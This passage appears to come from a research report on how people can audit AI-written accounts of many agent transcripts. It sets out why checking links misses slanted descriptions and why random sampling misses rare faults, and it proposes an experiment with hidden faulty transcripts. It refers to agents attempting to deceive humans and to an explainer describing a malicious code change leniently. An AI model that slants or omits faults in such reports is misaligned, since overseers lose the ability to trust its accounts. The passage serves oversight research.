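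Checking a sample of links is also a poor way to detect slant in an explainer's descriptions. In the account of the malicious code change, a link would have led to a real submission with a harmless description, and a hurried reviewer could have marked the claim as correct. If the explainer describes hundreds of episodes in the same forgiving way, hundreds of links can pass this check. To catch the slant, the reviewer has to read a few episodes in full and describe them independently before reading the explainer's description.

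To find omissions, the reviewer has to pick random messages or transcripts from the record and check whether the account covers them. This works well for common events but much less well for rare ones. If three of 1,300 transcripts contain something serious, a random sample of 100 has only about a 21% chance of including any of them. Wijk and colleagues similarly say that their search for attempts to deceive humans can't rule out worse examples that occurred only a few times. Finding rare faults requires searching the whole record, which is why an AI has to do it.

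None of the controlled human studies in earlier sections comes near this scale, so they can't show how many faults a person would catch with an AI-written account of a thousand agents, or whether any interface would help. The Hugging Face investigation can't show this either, because it had no comparison team and no complete list of faults.

Researchers could begin to measure this with a small experiment that hides 20 faulty transcripts among 1,000 sound ones and gives several small teams two days each to find them. Some teams would get only a search tool, others an AI-written account with links, and others the same account plus a random sample of transcripts to read first.
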